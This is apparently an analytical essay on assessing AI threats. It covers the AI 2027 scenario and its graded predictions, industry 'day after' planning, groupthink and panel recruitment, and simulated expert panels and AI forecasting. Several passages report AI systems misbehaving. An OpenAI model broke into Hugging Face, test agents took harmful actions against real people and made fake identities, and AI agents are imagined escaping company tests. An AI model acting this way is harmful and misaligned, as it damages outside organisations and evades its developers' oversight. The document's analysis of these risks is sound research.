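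Vividness also helps people understand ideas. In *AI in Fiction and the Future of War*, published by The Strategy Bridge, David Benson, who teaches strategy at an American air force school, warns that great storytellers trick strategists into mistaking stories for predictions. But he also admits that he properly grasped AI coaching, which he was working on at the time, only after reading a comic about it.

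### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) meant *AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, as a forecast. *AI 2027* follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research. During 2027 they go from automating all coding to superintelligence. The scenario has two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown".

AI 2027's five authors wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and continued until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on trend lines, wargames, experts' comments and experience at OpenAI. Eli Lifland, one of the five, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had found no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through. This method has an advantage over naming a date for superintelligence, because the authors must also say what governments, rivals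 and investors are doing in the meantime. The drawback is that the scenario comes true only if a very long series of events all happen. The authors accepted that being concrete meant depicting one of many possible futures.

In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario.

The year in the title was easy to misread. It was the authors' single most likely year, but they thought a later date more likely than not. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 17%, 2029 14% and all later years 49%, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029. At the launch, Scott Alexander, another of the authors, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change", and suggested thinking of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. But a caveat in a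 blog post has less influence on readers than a date in a title. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario's front page to prevent misunderstandings.

#### How it has fared

*AI 2027* makes many checkable predictions, and its team has graded them. The table draws on Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and the team's August review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

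| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on the software test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth this by October |
| Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months |
| China consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
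| The leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disgruntled insiders by mid-2026 | Not achieved, in the authors' view |

In February 2026 the authors put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and in August at 70% to 90%. These estimates depend on how they average the results. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging individual predictions gave 75%.

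METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up by November less than a 4% chance. In August, AI's contribution to research had been much further behind schedule than their other measures. The five-month figure is very imprecise, because METR wouldn't be surprised if the true overall rate was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

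Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, slipped from 2027 to 2028 before publication. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts a different milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In April Kokotajlo moved this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November the whole team forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

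This is a good record for such a specific story, but not all of it is due to the storytelling, since the predictions that held up best mostly continued trends in technology and money. The political predictions did worse. The authors call their prediction about public concern over AI their biggest error, though they suspect they chose a poor measure of it. As a literal sequence of events, *AI 2027* was wrong by mid-2026, because China hadn't done what the plot required. It was still useful because its authors could compare its dated predictions with what happened. Kokotajlo describes the method as writing a detailed trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are roughly on track and then adjusting the trajectory's speed.

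Readers whom the scenario persuaded to expect faster progress probably had a more accurate view as a result. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. The scenario countered an error that most people were making, but a government can't count on the next scenario to do the same.

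### The companies' "day after" exercises

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin with AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with someone misusing a model that was already available. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months.

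An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning consists mainly of racing to educate members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that would follow a disaster.

Sean Lawson thinks officials in the 1990s imagined too many technological threats. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) calls the plot a 30-year-old script in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario prompts it to act sooner. The press then treats the scenario as evidence of the threat, on the grounds that such serious people wouldn't worry about nothing.

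The name comes from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND turned "the day after" into a planning method in the 1990s, and Smith and colleagues use the same name for the series that includes their "Robot Insurgency" games. In a RAND scenario published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson points out that the United States is now at war with Iran, and that cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response.

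Lawson had made a similar case about older cyber scenarios in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*. The supposed attackers changed from terrorists after September 2001 to Saddam Hussein's Iraq before the 2003 war, and later to a mix of states and their proxies, while the imagined disaster stayed much the same. If a scenario stays the same however the facts about its attackers change, those facts probably weren't what made people believe it.

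Some coverage of AI fits Lawson's description. In February, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) devoted a whole newsletter, headed "What a catastrophic AI cyberattack will look like", to the first big AI-enabled attacks, though none had happened.

#### The incidents of 2026

The older objection to these fears, made in RUSI's *AI and Cyber* soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model, was that threats were being extrapolated without "empirically verifiable evidence and experience". Some such evidence existed by October 2026.

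In July an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been told. On 5 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, AI agents took potentially harmful action against real people and organisations. The agents created fake identities, among other things, according to a column in SaportaReport, an Atlanta news site. In September the consulting firm Booz Allen confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 could break into a realistic company network by itself, according to OODA Loop's *Companies Have 6 Months to Prepare for Automated Attacks*. Criminals are using AI too. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used Chinese AI tools to steal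 the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers.

Lawson's objection applies more strongly to some steps of the companies' scenario than to others. The first steps no longer have to be imagined, because AI agents have broken into real organisations without their developers intending it, and at least once the developer was slow to notice. These incidents support a warning about break-ins, but none of them cut off a city's power or water, or stopped a country's banks from working. The step from a break-in to a national emergency is still imagined, and so is the public revolt. The revolt is especially doubtful because *AI 2027* was least accurate about public concern, although it was predicting concern without a disaster to provoke it.

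The forecast of six to twelve months is also too vague to check, because nobody has said what counts as a "major event". Some people might say the Hugging Face break-in already qualifies. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoided this problem by setting a threshold of deaths and damage before anyone answered.

Lawson also suspects the companies' motives and compares their scenarios to marketing. Companies that hope to influence legislation have a reason to choose which disasters Congress hears about. That is a reason for someone other than the companies to estimate the odds, but it doesn't make the disasters less likely. Lawson accepts that contingency planning is worthwhile.

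Alarm can do harm even when the threat is real. Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) found that many corporate security chiefs had larger budgets for defending against AI attacks but were too overwhelmed by decisions to act. Advice on what to fix first would help them more than another frightening story.

### Safeguards

Authors should state a scenario's purpose on its first page. If it is meant to test defences, it needs no probability, and nobody should quote it as a prediction. If it is a forecast, the authors should say how likely they think the main outcome is, and whether the dates are their median estimates or earlier ones. If it is meant to persuade legislators, they should say that too.

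Reading rival scenarios keeps evaluators from treating one plot as the whole threat. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to their scenario. Its two endings are only partly rivals, because both start from roughly the same premises. A government would learn more from a scenario that reaches the same harm by another route and one that starts from the same facts but ends without a disaster. Tetlock's result is a reason to make evaluators divide 100% probability among all the alternatives, including "none of these", before they read the full stories.

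People who didn't write the scenario should assign the probabilities, as Carpenter and colleagues propose. Officials can also easily check whether a story is swaying its evaluators by adapting the Istanbul experiment. Half the evaluators, chosen at random, would see only the outcome, for instance "a cyberattack cuts off power to a million people for a week in 2027". The rest would judge the full scenario leading to it. If the second group gives a higher probability, either the story has misled them or the first group has missed a cause. The two groups should then compare reasons before anyone reports a figure.

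The wording of the question matters too. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what *percentage* of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked *how many of 100 men*, 25% did. This fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Evaluators could imagine 1,000 versions of next year and estimate in how many an AI agent enters a power company's network, and in how many of those there is also a blackout. Imaginary years are harder to count than men in a survey, so the benefit may be smaller, but somebody would notice if the second number were larger than the first.

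## Does structure protect a panel from groupthink?

People use "groupthink" to describe both evaluators who privately doubt a scenario but go along with the group and evaluators who all share the same blind spot. Careful wording can't help with either problem, and the remedies differ. Anonymity can protect a panel member who privately disagrees, but it can't supply a view that nobody on the panel holds.

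### Janis's theory

The psychologist Irving Janis developed his theory of groupthink in the early 1970s by studying American decisions that ended badly, including the failure to defend Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two that went well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

According to the theory summarised in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998), groupthink is most likely in a close-knit group that has little contact with outside experts and does little research. Its leader pushes a favourite option, and its members are under stress and see little hope of finding anything better. They come to feel invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, stereotype their opponents and censor their own doubts. Some act as "mindguards",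 who keep unwelcome information from the others. The group then considers few alternatives and neglects the risks of the one it prefers.

Janis recommended that leaders keep their opinions to themselves at first and assign the same problem to several separate groups. He also recommended that members consult outsiders and take turns as devil's advocate.

Groupthink is much better known than the evidence for it warrants. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years, and none supported the whole theory, in which certain conditions produce symptoms of groupthink that lead to faulty decision-making. Few experiments found that groups under those conditions made worse decisions. Janis's original cases are weak evidence because he built the theory to fit them.

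Some parts of Janis's theory have held up better than others, according to Esser's (1998) study-by-study review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*. A meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between a group's closeness and the quality of its decisions, although Janis thought closeness was the most important condition for groupthink. In several experiments, members of close groups censored themselves less than members of other groups. The results for leadership were fairly consistent. Groups with directive leaders usually mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer solutions. Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten historical cases and found that faulty organisation and procedures mattered, while closeness did not.

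This is encouraging for structured panels, since organisers can change a panel's procedure more easily than the friendships among its members. Esser describes a jury that met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed no symptoms of it. The researchers who studied the jury credited this mainly to its methodical way of working. In one experiment, groups that had to agree unanimously made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority, and neither Delphi nor IDEA requires agreement.

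### When members keep quiet

A member who goes along with a group may be hiding a disagreement or may have come to share the group's view. Esser reports that Clark McCauley reanalyzed Janis's cases and judged that six decisions involved groupthink. In two of them, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, advisers agreed in public without being convinced. In the other four, they had persuaded themselves. An anonymous questionnaire might have revealed the advisers' doubts about the Bay of Pigs, but it would have done little in the four cases where advisers had few doubts left to report.

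Experiments with computer-supported meetings support the same conclusion. When people could contribute anonymously, they contributed more and were especially likely to criticise, but the groups did not make better decisions. The added criticism is still a good reason to collect answers anonymously, because a government needs to hear objections, though someone then has to follow them up.

Anonymity also hides panellists' expertise. A virologist's doubt about whether a beginner could grow a virus deserves more weight than a novelist's, but readers can't tell them apart if the comments carry no names. Delphi organisers could label each comment with its writer's field if the panel is big enough that the label wouldn't identify anyone.

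#### What disagreement does

A group can fail without any pressure to conform. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. In most groups, each student saw only part of this information, so the best candidate appeared to have three good points and three bad ones, and each of the others four good and two bad. These groups could identify the best candidate only by combining what their members knew.

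The researchers asked for everyone's preference before the discussion and used the answers to form the groups:

| Group | Groups choosing the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 100% |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 62% |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One group compared preferences and decided without mentioning any facts about the candidates. A lone dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

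Garold Stasser and William Titus, however, who devised this kind of experiment in 1985, found no benefit from disagreement. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also had to group people by the preferences they already had, so the assignment wasn't fully random. Still, their result suggests that a panel should circulate facts and reasons along with its estimates. Organisers could ask each member, "What do you know about this that the others probably don't?"

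### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A panel that lacks a dissenter can appoint one. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), Berkeley social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on whether this works.

In one experiment, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant favoured a low sum, and the messages they saw from the others were scripted. In some sessions everyone seemed to agree. In others, one person argued for a high sum, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with the same arguments in both cases. People who faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more arguments for the position they already held.

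*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes the other experiment, which gave groups a management problem. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. Only the sincere dissenter led people to propose more solutions, and more creative ones. Even the advocate known to believe the argument had no such effect, although the script was the same. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

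These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and a longer list of ideas doesn't always lead to a better decision. But *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) found a similar result with 201 employees and managers. Groups tended to look for information that supported the option they already preferred, and real disagreement among members did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did.

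Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews which found that devil's advocacy and related techniques improve group decisions, though they point out that the benefit might come from the orderly procedure. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) found that groups persisted less with a losing investment when their members disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. Assigned dissent may therefore work best as an addition to real dissent.

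This is a problem for red cells. Readers of the CIA cell's memos, for example, may have taken the special stamp as a sign that they needn't change their minds. An agency could look for a sincere dissenter first. If ten members of a panel put the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic near 1% and one says 60%, the organisers could invite that person to argue for the higher estimate openly, since he or she presumably believes it.

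### Who gets invited

None of this helps if the organisers invited nobody who would say 60%. Hardliners wanted a different view of Soviet aims, and Team B gave them one largely because of who was on the panel.

Discussion often won't correct a lopsided choice of members. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both sides ended four months of argument about where they began. If six members of a hypothetical eleven-person panel put the chance of some AI disaster at 1% and five put it at 20%, the median is 1%. If one of the six is ill and the organisers invite someone from the other camp instead, the median becomes 20%. A single invitation can therefore change the panel's answer even when the procedure is anonymous, fair and well run.

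AI specialists do divide into camps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters of beliefs. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that its users can control and switch off. People in the other expect advanced AI to act as an agent with drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Answers also differed by job. These are average ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), where AGI means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists:

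| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

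A government would hear that the risks are somewhat overstated if it recruited only from industry, and the opposite if it recruited only safety researchers. The two groups also know different things. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Safety researchers knew such ideas well but were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts.

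The least worried people knew the least about AI safety, which Field takes as a reason to explain the concepts better. Knowing less may be why they worry less, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

Field's survey is itself an example of how recruitment shapes a panel. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people who received it replied. Most of the people contacted had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, while most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged. All nine published averages for the safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. The gap between the groups is large enough to take seriously, but a group this small, mostly from one programme, can't represent a whole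 field.

Saeri and colleagues' panel was lopsided by country and employer as well as by discipline. Employees of leading AI companies know about models that outsiders haven't seen, but their salaries and shares give them a reason to play down some dangers and perhaps to exaggerate how powerful their products are. Researchers at charities that exist to prevent AI catastrophes have a stake too. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave hardly anybody who knows the subject, so it makes more sense to include people with different interests, publish those interests and report each group's answers separately.

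### What ten judges are worth

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, and people with similar training read the same papers and make similar mistakes.

Suppose *n* judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *ρ*. If each judge's error has variance σ², the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

The average of *m* independent judges has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

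$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For ten judges with a correlation of 0.4, this is

$$\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.4}\approx 2.2$$

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.7 independent judges. Inviting more people of the same kind hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.4, a hundred judges are equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones, and 2.5 is the limit however many are added.

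Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out these limits and called them "remarkably low". *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) similarly finds that in a survey of professional forecasters, each additional forecast improved the average by much less than the one before.

Correlations of this size do occur. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, recorded whether each expert's middle estimate was too high or too low on questions with known answers. The average correlation was 0.55 among eight experts on how material from a nuclear accident spreads through the air, and 0.32 among five investment managers forecasting Dutch office rents. If the sizes of their errors were as correlated as the directions, ten such experts would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones in the first case and 2.6 in the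 second.

But many panels may be better than this. Kallen and Cooke could rule out independence in only 12 of the 26 panels they tested, and the investment managers weren't among the 12. The test usually detected dependence in panels that answered many questions, so it may have missed it in those that answered only a few.

Nobody can measure how correlated panellists' errors are for AI catastrophes, because there are no outcomes to compare with the forecasts. Organisers could measure the correlation on short-run questions about AI, but that would miss a mistake that everyone makes every time. In the 2022 tournament, for example, averaging the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of AI progress would still have given answers that were too low.

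### The same stories

Mixing novelists and engineers may add less variety to a panel than their different training suggests, because they may have grown up on the same films. In an interview with Kane, *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*, the historian argues that the people building a society run by privately owned machines read a lot of science fiction and read it badly. Finn (2026), who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, takes up the argument in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, noting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, referred to the film *Her* when introducing a version of ChatGPT, and that AI researchers joke about building Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

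Officials draw on fiction too, as Richard Clarke did with Tom Clancy's thrillers. If a ministry's staff, technical advisers and hired novelists all suggest a machine that prevents anyone from switching it off, they may all have taken the idea from the same film.

The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. A joke about Skynet doesn't show where an engineer's threat scenarios come from. Finn's column draws heavily on Lepore's book, so the two are not quite independent sources. People can also take opposite lessons from the same story. Lepore and Finn both complain that technologists find something to aspire to in stories written as warnings. Shared reading is therefore more likely to make panel members propose the same scenarios than to make them agree on the probabilities.

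Organisers could check for shared sources by asking everyone to name the film, book or news story closest to each scenario they submit. Officials should treat scenarios with the same source as one idea when they count how many groups thought of it independently. A scenario from a film can still be right, but its popularity is weak evidence for it.

### People who would bear the harm

Organisers rarely choose panel members because they are vulnerable to AI's harms. Such people might notice weaknesses that specialists miss. They may also judge severity better, since a small financial loss can be disastrous for someone with no savings. Including them is also fairer, because officials are deciding which risks these people will have to live with.

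Many non-specialists know little about what AI can do. Including them improves a panel's average only if their errors differ enough from the specialists' errors to make up for being larger.

Suppose the correlation between errors is 0.4 for any two specialists and for any two outsiders, but only 0.1 for a specialist and an outsider. Ten specialists are then worth 2.2 independent specialists, while five specialists and five equally accurate outsiders are worth 3.2. If the outsiders' typical error is 30% larger than the specialists', the mixed panel is worth 2.4, still slightly better than ten specialists. If it is 50% larger, the mixed panel is worth 2.0, and the government would have done better to invite only specialists.

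The best mix of panelists also depends on the panel's size. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* shows mathematically that a small group should consist mostly of the most accurate type of forecaster, and a large group mostly of the type whose members' errors overlap least. A five-person panel on whether AI can help someone grow a virus should therefore consist mostly of people who understand viruses and AI, while a panel of 60 has room for many other kinds of people.

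Nobody seems to have measured how accurately people exposed to AI's harms judge them, so the 30% and 50% are only illustrations. Their accuracy surely depends on the question. A nurse would probably be poor at judging whether an AI agent could get into a hospital's network, but much better than the agent's designers at predicting what would happen on the ward during the first six hours without patient records.

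## Can AI models do the imagining?

A ministry that can't recruit a virologist, a banker and a nurse for a week could ask an AI model to answer as each of them. In threat assessment, models could stand in for experts on a panel, forecast events and write the scenarios. Only writing scenarios is imagining in the ordinary sense, but the other two uses are easier to test because some of the questions have known answers.

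### Simulated experts

People who understand both AI and a field such as virology are rare, and their time is expensive. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gave these reasons for considering simulated experts. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. They had AI models fill every role instead, including the organiser's.

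Their panel has five members, all running on the same model. Each gets the same question and evidence but a different persona, which describes a specialist with a particular outlook. In the usual Delphi rounds, the members give estimates, plausible ranges and reasons, and another model acts as mediator, summarising the answers between rounds. A program combines the final estimates, usually by taking the mean or median. The only human work is writing the question and collecting the evidence.

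Nobody knows the true chance that a ransomware attack on a hospital will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz couldn't simply mark the answers. They first tested the panels on a similar problem with known answers, which was how often various AI agents succeed at the hacking tasks in three published benchmarks. They hid one result at a time, showed the panel the others and asked for the missing figure. These are the average errors in percentage points:

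| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Averaging the other agents' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

Both models are now more than a year old, and two open-weight models, which anyone can download, did about as well. The panellists' ranges were less reliable than their estimates. The ranges contained the true value 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

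This is a fairly easy test, though. The panel knew the agents' names and how similar agents had scored, so it mostly had to compare a familiar agent with similar ones. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates bore little relation to the actual scores. On CyberGym, the panel made its largest errors when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Threat assessors often face that harder problem because they ask about models more capable than today's.

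#### Comparing them with people

Lorenz and Fritz also gave the simulated panels questions that human panels had already answered. In one study, two human panels had estimated how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with help from AI models of increasing ability. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates were only 5.0 points from the first human panel's, and so at least 11.6 from the second's. The Opus 4.1 panel rated the risk higher, and its estimates were 12.8 points from the first human panel's.

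The simulated and human panels disagreed more on long-range questions. In a 2019 study, experts estimated how much the ice sheets will add to sea levels. For 2050 with strong warming, the human median was 120 millimetres and both models' medians were about 65. For 2300, the two models differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. The disagreement is more striking because the models may well have seen the human results in their training data.

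Simulated experts can share a mistake, as they did on one ransomware question. The evidence sheet gave the share of victims who pay as 30% and the amount they pay as $550,000. The panels were supposed to start from the $550,000, but four of the five members of each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. The wording was ambiguous, and models from two different developers mostly read it the same way. Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the panellists' reasoning, then clarified the question and ran it again. The GPT-5.1 panel's new answers were within 6% of the human median. To fix such a fault after a human study, an organiser would have to call all the experts back.

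The human answers to that question came from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which had already compared nine human experts with simulated ones in 2025. The two groups gave similar probabilities. For quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, the simulated experts often predicted much less uplift from AI, and they also estimated a lower total risk. This gap was wider for questions about more capable AI, and on those questions the simulated experts were also notably more certain than the humans.

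For the other eight scenarios in that work, simulated experts estimated the uplift, and one human checked all the values for implausible ones. If the same gap applies there, a human panel would have given higher totals, though not necessarily more accurate ones. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Changing the model might also change the result considerably. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware questions, Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than GPT-5.1 of how much capable AI would increase the number of attackers and attacks.

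Changing the persona makes less difference than changing the model. In the first round of that exercise, answers differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the panellists had seen the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. An official who saw five "specialists" agree to within half a point might think the matter settled, even though another company's model would have given a noticeably different answer. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat first-round differences and disagreement between models as better signs of uncertainty than the panel's final spread.

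### Forecasting

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from databases of things like share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A system from Cassi AI was the first AI to overtake the superforecasters' median on the market questions. The institute added that the overall results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

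In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving since. It also said that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals, and had hardly updated their forecasts. It added that some of the "market" questions were about matters anyone could look up in a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

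Superforecasters had raised similar doubts months earlier. Their median forecast was that AI would beat ForecastBench's human standard by 2028. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many thought an early win would mean little. One forecaster pointed out that if enough systems took the test, one would eventually pass by chance.

The most important objection for threat assessment is that the systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price for each market question, and that price is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 entries with these prices. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by submitting the prices, and none did reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came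 closest to beating them.

Dominus also reports that ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Few threat scenarios have a market price, so an official can't assume that a system will do as well on them as it does on market questions. The specialised systems have better research tools than these simple models and should lose less without a price, but it isn't clear how much less.

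#### Live tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a comparison that avoids the problem of old human forecasts. In spring 2026 ten of its professional forecasters (Pros) and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions about events that hadn't happened yet. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions and hid the Pros' forecasts from them. The Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss them, which also meets part of Good Judgment's complaint. Wilson gives the results since 2024, in which zero would be a tie:

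| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Significant human lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros'. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 99.7% as much.

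In its July post, Good Judgment took comfort from the Pros' large leads on Metaculus, but the results of these two seasons have made those leads out of date. The best individual forecasters are still human, but the number of Pros who beat every bot fell from nine of the ten in the spring to four in the summer.

Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that it had come close, mainly because a model can do a week's research in half an hour. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so people on both sides of this argument have a commercial interest in it. The Metaculus results support his later view, at least for questions that resolve within a few months.

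#### Leaked answers

Some earlier claims of parity relied on backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. Backtests give results in hours instead of months, but the answers may be in the model's training data, and telling a model to ignore that data doesn't reliably work. The model's search tool may also return an article written after the event.

A few leaked answers can decide a close comparison between AI and human forecasters. The AIA Forecaster system had a reported Brier score of 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. A system exactly as good as the superforecasters would also score 0.108 if it found the answers to about 3% of the questions. The system's developers checked for leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results, but a forecast can draw on many results, so the share of forecasts affected could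 be higher. Live tournaments avoid the problem because the outcomes aren't known yet.

#### What the scores leave out

Much of threat assessment consists of conditional questions, such as how likely an epidemic would be if AI could coach beginners through growing a virus. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is preparing a new test.

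AI forecasters have also underestimated AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI's agents solved one by the end of August. Part of the cause may be advice that works well on other topics. Metaculus tells its own bots to describe one scenario in which the answer is yes and one in which it is no, and then to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". Anyone adapting such a bot for AI threats should at least test it without that sentence.

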